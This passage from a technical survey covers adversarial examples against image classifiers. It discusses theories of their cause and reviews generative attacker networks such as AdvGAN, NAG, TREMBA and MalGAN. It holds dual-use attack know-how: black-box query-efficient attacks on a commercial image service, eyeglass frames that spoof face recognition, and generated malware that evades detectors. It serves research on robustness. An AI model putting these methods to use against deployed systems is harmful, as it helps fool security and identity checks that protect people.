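2. Choose a target label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, for example one that turns every "dog" into "frog".
3. Use PGD to perturb the image slightly until the network gives it the target label.
4. Replace the true label with the target label. To a person, the result is an ordinary picture of a dog with the label "frog".
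5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with a few broad classes. The last row is the most surprising. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. If it had learned what people see in its training pictures, it would have called dogs frogs and got almost every test image wrong. It must have learned real information about frogs from perturbations that people can hardly see.

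In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images that contained only the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images was somewhat robust. This result has held up less well. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network scored 61.6%.

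### What survived the replies

Distill published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that with random target labels, PGD can also add a trace of a robust feature, such as a faint outline, which the new network could learn from. A linear classifier that used only robust features scored 23.5% after training on the random-label images. Goh compares this with 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet, and the matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. After training on the fixed-rule images, the same classifier scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, so this objection does not undermine the more surprising result.

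Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the perturbations were not necessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, then trained a new network on only the 18,768 training images that the first had mislabelled, using the wrong labels it had given them. The new network scored 49.7% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the first network, which produced them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree that information passes from one network to the other, but argue that this information consists of useful features, as they had proposed.

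*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) provides the best evidence on this point. Nakkiran changed PGD so that it fooled one network while ten others, trained in the same way, kept giving the correct label. At a budget of 8/255, the images fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD images fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule. A new network trained on ordinary PGD images labelled 23.7% of test images correctly, compared with only 2.5% for one trained on images from the changed PGD. The attacked network had supplied wrong labels in both cases, so leaking labels cannot fully explain what the new networks learned.

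Nakkiran's result also shows that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network and contain nothing useful about the target class. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and write that they never meant to deny it. They claim that fixing such quirks will not be enough, because attacks can also exploit features that really do predict the label.

Crawford and colleagues have since measured how common each kind is. They trained four more copies of an undefended CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights and checked how far each perturbation moved the copies' average output. They count an example as a bug if that output barely moves. With a cutoff at a tenth of the usual difference between images of the two classes, 64.3% of successful examples were bugs at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the budget most papers use. Very small perturbations therefore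 mostly exploit quirks of the attacked network, while those at 8/255 almost always exploit features that other networks share.

The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 to 27.8%, but the perturbation needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013 on average. The average was 0.051 in an adversarially trained network.

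In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues question whether non-robust features should be called useful. They trained networks on images that contained only such features, using methods that don't need labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, the networks reached 31% of the accuracy that the same method achieved with natural images. With robust features, the worst case was 79%. They call the non-robust features shortcuts that work for one way of learning. That is a good reason not to think of these features as knowledge about frogs in general, but they do work for classifiers trained with labels, which are the targets of the attacks in question.

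### Too little data, and errors that are always close by

Schmidt and colleagues gave a statistical explanation in a 2018 paper, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They proved that in one simple setting a single training example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions, whatever the learning algorithm.

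In an invented example, each image has 10,000 pixels, and in each pixel the two classes differ by a signal of +1 or −1, with added noise that has a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier made from one labelled image uses that image's pixel values as its weights. On new images its score averages 10,000 in favour of the correct label and typically varies by about 2,550, so it is almost never wrong. But most of each weight is noise, which the attacker can exploit along with the signal. By changing every pixel by 0.3, the attacker lowers the score by about 12,200 and flips most labels. If the classifier averages 25 labelled images instead, much of the noise in the weights cancels, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 3,500.

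Nakkiran found a similar effect in a real network. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained on 10,000 such images was still robust after one pass through the training set. By the time it had fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its answer on almost every test image.

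The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the problem, though. Schmidt and colleagues also described a setting with black-or-white pixels in which no extra data is needed if the classifier first rounds each pixel. A shortage of data also cannot be the only cause. If perturbations exploited only accidental patterns in one training set, a new network could not have learned to classify unseen images from Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled ones.

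There are also geometric reasons to think that any classifier with some errors must have errors close to most inputs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued this in 2019 using random noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels moves the image by about 39 in $\ell_2$. If the classifier mislabels 1% of such noisy copies, a theorem about the normal distribution guarantees that at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of a mislabelled image. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can move the image much further than that, by about 12. In so many dimensions, mislabelled images can be very close even when random noise rarely produces them.

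The theorem holds for every classifier, including people, so the remaining question is why networks err under noise as often as they do. Other versions of the argument assume that the data fill a simple shape such as a sphere. In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated the limit from real image collections and found that the best networks of the time were far more vulnerable than the geometry required.

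### Features that share the same neurons

A newer explanation starts from how networks store what they learn. A layer with 20 neurons can represent 100 features if each feature is a direction in the space of the neurons' outputs and the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It works because few features are active in any one image. If the features have strengths $a_i$ and directions $v_i$, all of length 1, the network reads feature $j$ as

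$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

and the sum is interference from the others. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the "frog" feature by 0.1. An ordinary image activates two or three of them, so the interference is small. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 adds 1.0 to "frog" without adding anything that looks like a frog.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became easier to attack. When they trained the networks on adversarial examples, the networks packed in fewer. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, because nobody knows how to change superposition directly in a real network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool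 that approximately rebuilds a layer's output from a few features at a time, and its errors were smaller on adversarially trained versions of the network. This result fits their explanation, but it also fits the one from Ilyas and colleagues, since a network that has dropped its non-robust features has fewer features to store.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derives the best attack on a small artificial network using only the overlaps between its features. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

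The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the last stage of a CIFAR-10 vision transformer and measured how well overlaps between classes predicted a perturbation's side effects on other classes' scores. The correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions, but that network was only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Crowding in the last layer is a minor factor in the more accurate network, and most of the interference in earlier layers remains unmeasured. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that vulnerability requires it.

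### Which explanations account for transfer

Scattered pockets, small training sets and high-dimensional geometry all put errors near each image, but they do not explain why two separately trained networks make the same error. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that linearity explained it. They supposed that every network roughly resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data, and tested this with examples made for a maxout network. When a linear softmax classifier also got an example wrong, it chose the maxout network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Linear behaviour thus accounts for much of the agreement, but the argument depends on the assumption that different networks learn similar weights.

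Non-robust features explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If a faint pattern predicts "frog", any network trained on similar pictures is likely to find it. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they don't transfer and networks learn almost nothing from them.

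Superposition could also explain transfer if networks arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often features occurred together in their artificial data. When the features were independent, each network arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. The share rose to 98% when a strong pattern of co-occurrence made every network arrange them in nearly the same way. The two accounts are compatible, since the data could determine both which patterns a network learns and which of them interfere. The features account has better support for now because its main experiments used ordinary image classifiers.

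### Whether the same changes affect people

Goodfellow once argued that people must be immune to adversarial examples. Adversarial examples transfer between models, so if human brains made the same kind of mistake, the examples would work on us as optical illusions. He later helped run two experiments that complicate this argument.

In the first, which Elsayed and colleagues published in 2018, people saw a picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, changing each pixel by at most 32 brightness levels out of 255. People chose the wrong label more often when the perturbation targeted it. Turning the perturbation upside down before adding it had less effect, so the loss of picture quality did not fully explain the mistakes. But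 a change of 32 levels is easy to see, and people rarely have to identify something so quickly.

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in a 2023 study. They showed people two versions of the same picture, for example of a vase, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. Neither did, and the choice could feel arbitrary, but people still picked the "cat" version more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels.

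The effect is much smaller in people than in networks. A perturbation of 2 levels can make an undefended network classify a vase as a cat with high confidence. In people, it slightly biases a forced choice between two pictures that both still look like a vase. Human vision therefore seems to respond weakly to some of the patterns that networks rely on, which suggests that not all of those patterns are meaningless to people.

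## Training a network to produce the attack

If a classifier relies on the same faint patterns in thousands of pictures, attacks on different pictures have much in common. PGD does not use this overlap, because it starts afresh on every image and discards its gradients afterwards. In 2017, several groups began to train neural networks to produce the perturbations instead. Once trained, such an attacker network produces a perturbation for a new image in a single forward pass, without computing any gradient of the classifier.

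Let $g_\phi$ be the attacker network, with weights $\phi$. Most designs are versions of one objective:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\text{fool}}(\theta,\ x+g_\phi(x)) + \beta\,\|g_\phi(x)\|\big]$$

The fooling loss, $L_{\text{fool}}$, is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on large perturbations. Training updates only $\phi$ and leaves the classifier's weights, $\theta$, fixed, as PGD does.

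A penalty discourages large perturbations but doesn't rule them out. To enforce a strict limit, the attacker can drop the penalty and write $g_\phi(x) = \epsilon\tanh(h_\phi(x))$, where $h_\phi$ is the network's raw output. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel can change by more than $\epsilon$.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of images through the attacker network to get one perturbation per image.
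2. Add the perturbations, clip the pixels to their legal range and run the results through the frozen classifier.
3. Compute the fooling loss and backpropagate it through the classifier to its input, then on through the attacker network to $\phi$.
4. Update $\phi$ and nothing else.

Step 3 computes the same input gradient that PGD uses. PGD uses it to alter a single image, while training uses it to adjust the network's weights, which are then used to attack every later image.

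This saving has a price. For any budget,

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[J(\theta, x+g_\phi(x), y)\big] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The right-hand side uses the best perturbation for each image separately, so no single function can do better. If an attacker network beats PGD at the same budget, PGD must have missed the best perturbation, and more steps or restarts may let it match the network.

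### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a separate attacker network for each target label. Their networks return the whole altered image, $g_\phi(x)$, and minimise

$$\beta\,\|g_\phi(x)-x\|_2 + \|p(g_\phi(x)) - r(p(x),t)\|_2$$

where $p(x)$ is the classifier's full list of probabilities and $t$ is the target label. The function $r$ reranks that list. It raises the target's probability to 1.5 times the current highest one, leaves the others alone and rescales everything to add up to 1. Suppose a classifier gives a handwritten 3 the probabilities 0.70 for "3", 0.20 for "8" and 0.10 for "7", and the target is "7". Reranking first changes 0.10 to 1.05, and rescaling then gives 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. The simpler choice would be to ask for 100% on "7". Baluja and Fischer expected reranking to require less distortion, because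 the altered digit still has to look more like a 3 than an 8 to the classifier.

On MNIST, their simplest attacker network made the classifier output the target label for 69.1% of digits with $\beta$ at 0.010, 84.1% at 0.005 and 95.9% at 0.001. When the attack succeeded, the classifier nearly always ranked the original label second. The digits looked less like the originals as $\beta$ fell, and there was no fixed limit on the size of the changes, so these rates can't be compared directly with PGD's.

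Baluja and Fischer then attacked Inception ResNet v2, a strong ImageNet classifier of the time, using binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra as target labels. Networks that redrew the whole picture succeeded on 56.6% to 92.1% of images, depending on the design and the target. Networks that only added a perturbation succeeded on 43.2% to 85.6% of images for three of the targets but on at most 0.2% for "volcano", even though Baluja and Fischer had used that label to tune their settings.

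The perturbation-only networks also learned to ignore most of their input. One added a faint piece of a soccer ball to the same corner of every picture. This was in effect a universal perturbation, although the network's training objective did not require one.

The attacks transferred poorly to other classifiers. An attacker network that succeeded on 82.5% of digits against the classifier it was trained to attack succeeded on 15.7% against a classifier of the same design trained from different starting weights, and on between 7.7% and 28.9% against four other classifiers. When Baluja and Fischer trained an attacker against three classifiers at once, it succeeded on 82.7% to 93.6% of digits against those three, and on 34.7% and 64.1% against the two left out of training.

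### Perturbations with a hard limit

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the penalty with a strict budget. Their attacker network produces a perturbation of any size, and a fixed final step multiplies it by

$$\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\epsilon}{\|g_\phi(x)\|}\Big)$$

If the largest change is 25 brightness levels and the limit is 10, scaling reduces every change to 40% of its size. This preserves the pattern, whereas clipping would reduce only the changes larger than 10.

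For untargeted attacks, the attacker network can be trained to minimise $-\log H$, where $H$ is the cross-entropy loss for the true label. The logarithm prevents vanishing gradients when the classifier is confident. With two labels, if the true label has a large lead of $z$ logits, $H$ is about $e^{-z}$ and barely changes with $z$. Its negative logarithm is about $z$, which has a slope of 1, so an image that the classifier labels with great confidence still contributes to updating the attacker network's weights.

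The same design can produce universal perturbations. The network then receives a fixed pattern of random numbers instead of an image, so it produces the same perturbation for every picture. The table shows the share of 50,000 ImageNet pictures whose label changed, with the budget in brightness levels.

| Classifier | Per image, 7 | Per image, 10 | Per image, 13 | Universal, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
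| VGG-16 | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% | 83.7% |
| VGG-19 | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% | 80.1% |
| Inception v3 | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% | 82.7% |

For VGG-16 at a budget of 10, the universal perturbation did better than the network that took each picture as input. That network could in principle have produced the universal perturbation every time, so its training must have left it far from the best solution. Ten steps of PGD at such budgets almost always fool an undefended classifier, so a success rate of 81% is low.

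Tailoring the perturbation to each picture helps more in targeted attacks. With ten randomly chosen target labels and a budget of 10, the average success rate against Inception v3 was 89.1% with a perturbation made for each picture and 52.0% with a universal one. A perturbation took 0.28 milliseconds to produce on a graphics card of the time.

Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. They chose a false set of labels for the whole scene as the target, and at a budget of 10 the model's output matched it on 96.3% of pixels. They changed only the fooling loss to suit the new output, whereas earlier attacks on such models had needed specially designed algorithms.

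### Many different universal perturbations

The 2016 algorithm for universal perturbations tends to find nearly the same pattern on every run. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, short for Network for Adversary Generation, wanted a network that could produce many. Its input is a list of ten random numbers, and each new list gives a new universal perturbation. Averaged over a batch, the loss is

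$$-\log(1-q_c)\ -\ \lambda\, d\big(p(x+\delta),\ p(x+\delta')\big)$$

Here $q_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to its original label $c$ after the perturbation, so the first term falls as the classifier loses confidence in that label. The second term compares two perturbations, $\delta$ and $\delta'$, on the same image. The distance $d$ is large when they push the classifier towards different wrong answers. Without the second term, the network could satisfy the objective by producing the same good pattern for every input.

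Fooling and diversity compete. Mopuri and colleagues measured diversity as the number of labels that made up 95% of the classifier's answers after the attack, and varied $\lambda$ on a ResNet-50:

| Weight on diversity, $\lambda$ | Labels changed | Labels making up 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

With $\lambda$ at 1 and a budget of 10 brightness levels, the perturbations changed between 77.6% and 96.4% of labels on seven ImageNet classifiers. The 2016 algorithm did slightly better on one of the six classifiers where both had results, and worse on the other five. The perturbations also transferred much better than those of Baluja and Fischer. When trained on VGG-19, these perturbations changed 65.4% to 80.6% of labels on the other six classifiers. They may transfer better partly because a universal pattern can't be tailored to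 the details of any one picture.

The amount of training data made a large difference. The share of changed labels against ResNet-152 was 61.5% after training on 1,000 images, 87.2% after 10,000 and 91.2% after 50,000. PGD needs no images beyond the one under attack.

### AdvGAN and the value of a discriminator

NAG is modelled on a GAN, but the frozen classifier takes the discriminator's place and only one network learns. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, kept a real discriminator as well. Their system, AdvGAN, has three networks: an attacker network $G$ that turns an image into a perturbation, a discriminator $D$ that learns to tell altered images from originals, and the frozen classifier. The loss has three terms:

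$$L = L_{\text{fool}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}$$

The fooling term is the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, which falls until the target label draws level with its strongest rival. The GAN term is

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1-D(x+G(x)))]$$

This is the ordinary GAN objective, with altered images in place of generated ones. The hinge term, $\mathbb{E}_x[\max(0, \|G(x)\|_2-c)]$, penalizes only perturbations larger than $c$. If $c$ is 2, a perturbation of size 1.5 gets no penalty and one of size 2.5 gets a penalty of 0.5.

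Xiao and colleagues tested the terms separately on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. The success rate was 86.2% with the fooling loss and a plain penalty on size, a combination similar to Baluja and Fischer's objective. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised the rate to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%.

The last step is surprising because the discriminator adds a requirement unrelated to fooling the classifier. The version without a discriminator could have produced every perturbation that the full system found, so the gain probably comes from smoother training or better-tuned weights between the terms. It could also partly be chance, since there is only one figure per version. By contrast, when Poursaeed and colleagues added a discriminator's loss to their fooling loss, their results got worse.

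The discriminator was meant to make the altered images look realistic. Xiao and colleagues showed 50 online workers 100 pairs of ImageNet-style pictures, each an original and its altered version, and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. But no input value had changed by more than 0.01, and people would probably struggle to spot PGD's perturbations at that size too. The study included no attack without a discriminator, so it didn't isolate the discriminator's effect.

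Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on classifiers trained to resist attacks, using perturbations computed on undefended versions of the same networks. AdvGAN fooled the defended classifiers on 5.6% to 29.5% of images. It beat both FGSM and an optimisation attack in 14 of 15 comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. A third of the defended classifiers had been trained against an iterative attack, although the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) objects that they had seen only FGSM examples in training. The more serious limitation is that the attacker in these tests didn't know about the defence. An attacker with the defended weights would train AdvGAN against those instead.

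To attack a target classifier with hidden weights, Xiao and colleagues trained a surrogate to imitate its outputs, then trained AdvGAN to fool the surrogate. When they trained the surrogate only once, on ordinary images, the attack fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet on just 10.3% of images. The surrogate was accurate on ordinary images but had not learned how the target classifies altered ones. They then alternated between retraining the surrogate on the target's outputs for AdvGAN's latest images and training AdvGAN further. This raised the success rate to 78.5%.

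### What 92.76% means

AdvGAN is often introduced with its score of 92.76% on a public contest. This score is the accuracy of the classifier under attack, not the attack's success rate, so a lower score is better for the attacker. For the contest, *mnist challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published the design and training code of an adversarially trained MNIST network but kept its weights secret. Contestants altered all 10,000 test digits by up to 0.3 per pixel, and the score was the share that the network still classified correctly. The network misclassified 724 of AdvGAN's digits, including any that it would have misclassified without the changes.

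The organisers later released the weights and accepted white-box attacks on the same network:

| Attack on the secret network | Weights available | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on three similar, adversarially trained networks | No | 93.54% |
| AdvGAN | No | 92.76% |
| PGD, one run of 100 steps | Yes | 92.52% |
| PGD, 50 runs of 100 steps | Yes | 89.62% |
| Square Attack (2020) | Yes | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack (2021) | Yes | 88.00% |

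AdvGAN finished first in the black-box contest, fooling the network on 78 more of the 10,000 digits than PGD did. That is a respectable result against a strong defence, but much weaker than it looks to a reader who mistakes 92.76%, the network's accuracy under attack, for the attack's success rate.

Xiao and colleagues also report a white-box comparison on a second network, whose weights were public from the start. AdvGAN reduced its accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD. That PGD score is typical of a single run, and on the secret network 50 restarts lowered PGD's score by almost three percentage points. The comparison therefore shows that AdvGAN can beat a brief search, as the inequality above allows, but not whether it beats a thorough one.

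### Searching inside a generator

An attacker can also generate a new picture instead of altering an existing one. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song et al., 2018) uses a GAN already trained to generate pictures of a requested class. Its generator $G(z, y)$ takes a list of random numbers $z$, called the latent vector, and a label $y$. The attacker searches for a latent vector that produces a picture of class $y$ that the classifier labels as something else. Researchers call the results unrestricted adversarial examples, since there is no original image from which to measure a perturbation.

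*AT-GAN* (2019) writes out the quantity that the search minimises. If $x_z$ is the picture that the generator draws from $z$ for class $y$, it amounts to

$$\lambda_1 R(z) + \lambda_2 J_C(x_z, y) - \max_{k\neq y}\,\log p_k(x_z)$$

The first term keeps $z$ near a random starting point, so different starts give different pictures. Each entry of $z$ can move by up to $\epsilon$ without penalty, and $R(z)$ is the average excess beyond that. The second term is the cross-entropy loss of a separate classifier, $C$, which pushes the picture towards being recognised as class $y$. The third term rewards a confident wrong label from the target classifier, which gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$. All the networks stay frozen and only $z$ changes, so each example again needs its own search, now over latent vectors instead of pixels.

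The second term is the weak point because $C$ is itself a neural network and can accept a picture that a person would reject. *AT-GAN* notes that the method therefore needs people to check its output. A norm budget removes the need for this check, on the assumption that a small change to a picture does not change what it shows.

Song and colleagues' generator is trained without any information about the target classifier. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that this makes the attack easy to stop. If the defender trains the classifier on the pictures the search finds, the classifier soon correctly classifies whatever that generator can produce. The paper's alternative is to continue training the generator against the target classifier. The generator then produced adversarial examples about 80% of the time, in one forward pass each, and the same defence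 failed against it.

Latent vectors are also useful when the classifier's weights are hidden, because searching over a few hundred numbers takes fewer queries than searching over every pixel. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) applies a version of HopSkipJump, the attack that needs only labels, to the latent vectors of StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic faces. *AdvGAN++* (2019) feeds the attacker network the classifier's internal representation of the picture instead of the pixels, and reports higher success rates than AdvGAN.

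### A learned code that saves queries

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding*, objected that AdvGAN's alternating scheme takes many queries to adapt to each new target. Their attack, TREMBA, trains the network only once.

The attacker network has two halves. An encoder compresses an image into a short code $z$, and a decoder turns the code into a perturbation, $\epsilon\tanh(D(z))$. Huang and Zhang trained both halves to fool four surrogates together, using 49,000 ImageNet pictures. To attack an unknown classifier, they computed the code for a picture and sent the decoded result to the target. If it failed, they searched for a better code:

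1. Add small random changes $u_1,\dots,u_b$ to the code, each with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Decode each altered code, query the target on each resulting image and record the losses $L_1,\dots,L_b$.
3. Move the code by $-\frac{\eta}{b\sigma^2}\sum_k L_k u_k$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Changes that gave high losses push the code away from themselves, and the average estimates the gradient.
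4. Repeat until the label changes or the queries run out.

The attacker learns something useful from a larger share of queries by randomly changing the latent code rather than the pixels, because each change to the code gives another perturbation of the sort that fooled the surrogates. Random pixel changes nearly always give meaningless noise.

The table shows targeted attacks on undefended ImageNet classifiers. The target class is "tench", a fish, and the perturbation limit is about 8 brightness levels. The method in the middle column starts from a PGD perturbation and estimates gradients from queries, using the same surrogates. The plain search in the last column uses no surrogate. The averages count each failure as 50,000 queries, with a correction for differences in success rates.

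| Classifier | TREMBA | Surrogate-guided rival | Plain search over pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 853 | 2,262 | 12,283 |
| ResNet-34 | 1,206 | 6,309 | 14,418 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,124 | 7,263 | 12,538 |
| MobileNet v2 | 1,210 | 10,048 | 10,276 |

TREMBA succeeded on 96.4% to 99.2% of pictures. Its perturbations contained visible traces of the target class, such as fish scales, which fits the view that attacks transfer because networks share features.

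TREMBA succeeded on 49.6% of pictures against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, using a defended network as the surrogate and an average of 5,985 queries. The best other method succeeded on 38.8%, with an average of 14,605 queries. Huang and Zhang also changed the top label that Google's commercial image service gave to nine of ten pictures, using an average of eight queries. Ten pictures are too few to estimate a success rate, but eight queries are unlikely to attract attention. TREMBA, like Baluja and Fischer's method, needs a separate attacker network for each target label.

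### Eyeglass frames and malware

In some attacks the permitted change is an object or a program. Sharif and colleagues first attacked face recognition in 2016 by optimising the colours of an eyeglass frame, printing it and wearing it. In one example from *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), the system mistook Lujo Bauer, one of the researchers, for the actress Milla Jovovich. Such frames fooled the system but looked odd to people.

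Sharif and colleagues called a later version adversarial generative nets. They collected images of real eyeglass frames and trained a generator against a discriminator on them, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023). They also trained the generator with a loss from the face-recognition model, so that the model would either fail to recognize the wearer or identify them as someone else. They attacked VGG-Face and OpenFace with both digital images and printed frames. The discriminator is more clearly useful here than in AdvGAN because, when trained on ordinary glasses, it can approximate "looks like ordinary glasses", which no norm can express.

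Hu and Tan (2017) applied the idea to malware detectors in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*. Their system, MalGAN, represents a program as a list of ones and zeros that record which system functions it uses. The attacker network receives this list and some random numbers, then outputs functions to add. It is not allowed to remove any, since that could break the malware.

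The detector's weights are hidden and it returns only a verdict, so Hu and Tan trained a substitute detector to imitate it. They trained the attacker network to lower the substitute's estimate of the probability that a program is malicious. The real detector's detection rate fell to almost zero. They report that retraining the detector on the new examples helps little, because the attacker can retrain MalGAN too.

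MalGAN's training can be unstable. In a reimplementation, *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested the attacker network against the detector after every pass through the data and kept the version that evaded it most often. The paper also suggested trying more stable kinds of GAN training. Another difficulty is that MalGAN produces only an altered list of ones and zeros, so even when the list evades the detector, the attacker still has to build a working program that matches it.

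### Learning from rewards, and diffusion models

All of these attacker networks learn from gradients that pass through a classifier or a surrogate. Baluja and Fischer suggested an alternative that needs neither: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The attacker network then outputs probabilities for different perturbations, $\pi_\phi(\delta\mid x)$. The attacker draws one, queries the target and assigns a reward $R$, for example 1 if the label changed and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the average reward is

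$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(\delta\mid x)\big]$$

The attacker can estimate the right-hand side from queries alone because it contains no gradient of the target. Training makes perturbations that earned a reward more probable. The method also suits malware, where the actions are edits to a file and can't be differentiated. However, it needs many queries, since a single reward reveals little about which of many pixel changes mattered.

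In 2025, Domico and colleagues trained an agent of this kind on CIFAR-10. Its success rate rose during training, and the median number of queries per adversarial example fell by about half. Square Attack can't improve this way because it carries no information from one picture to the next.

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs as generators of realistic pictures, and attackers now use them too. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. An attacker can nudge the unfinished picture at each step along the gradient of a fooling loss, so that the result looks natural to people but the classifier mislabels it. Usually neither the diffusion model nor the classifier is trained further. This method is closer to Song and colleagues' latent search than to AdvGAN, and it loses the main advantage of an attacker network,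 speed, because each example takes many passes through a large model. Someone still has to check that the finished picture shows what it was meant to show.

### How small an attacker network can be

Baluja and Fischer's attacker networks for ImageNet pictures had between 3.4 million and 233.7 million weights. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) used only 27. Their attacker is a filter with a three-by-three grid of weights for each colour channel, like those photo editors use to sharpen a picture. Each pixel's perturbation is a weighted sum of that pixel and its eight neighbours. They trained the filter like any attacker network, to raise a frozen classifier's loss, with a penalty on the filter's size.

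The filters changed between 30% and 80% of labels on three ImageNet classifiers. Training on a hundred pictures was enough to change 56% of labels on one of them. The filters also transferred well between classifiers. One trained on Inception v3 achieved 86% of the best filter's success rate on VGG-13 and 69% on ResNet-50. A filter has so few parameters that it can hardly store anything specific to one classifier.

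These perturbations are much larger than those of the fixed-budget ImageNet attacks above, though. Warnecke and Rieck limited them by signal-to-noise ratio, and their main setting of 20 decibels typically changes each pixel value by 25.5 brightness levels, about three times the maximum under a budget of 8/255. They call the filters a lower bound on what an untargeted attack should achieve. A larger attacker network has to be judged by how much it improves on a filter of 27 numbers, ideally under the same limit.

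### When training pays for itself

An attacker network is worth training if it saves more computation later than its training uses. If training takes $C$ passes, a search such as PGD takes $p$ passes per image, and the trained network takes one, the break-even number of images is

$$N = \frac{C}{p-1}$$

Baluja and Fischer's ImageNet networks provide real numbers for $C$. Each network trained for 6,400 steps on batches of 20, or 128,000 images. For every image, the classifier runs forward on the original and both forward and backward on the altered version, while the attacker network runs forward and backward once. That makes five passes per image and 640,000 in total, assuming a pass through either network takes the same amount of compute.

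| Search that the network replaces | Passes per image | Break-even number of images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 640,000 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 20 | about 33,700 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 40 | about 16,400 |
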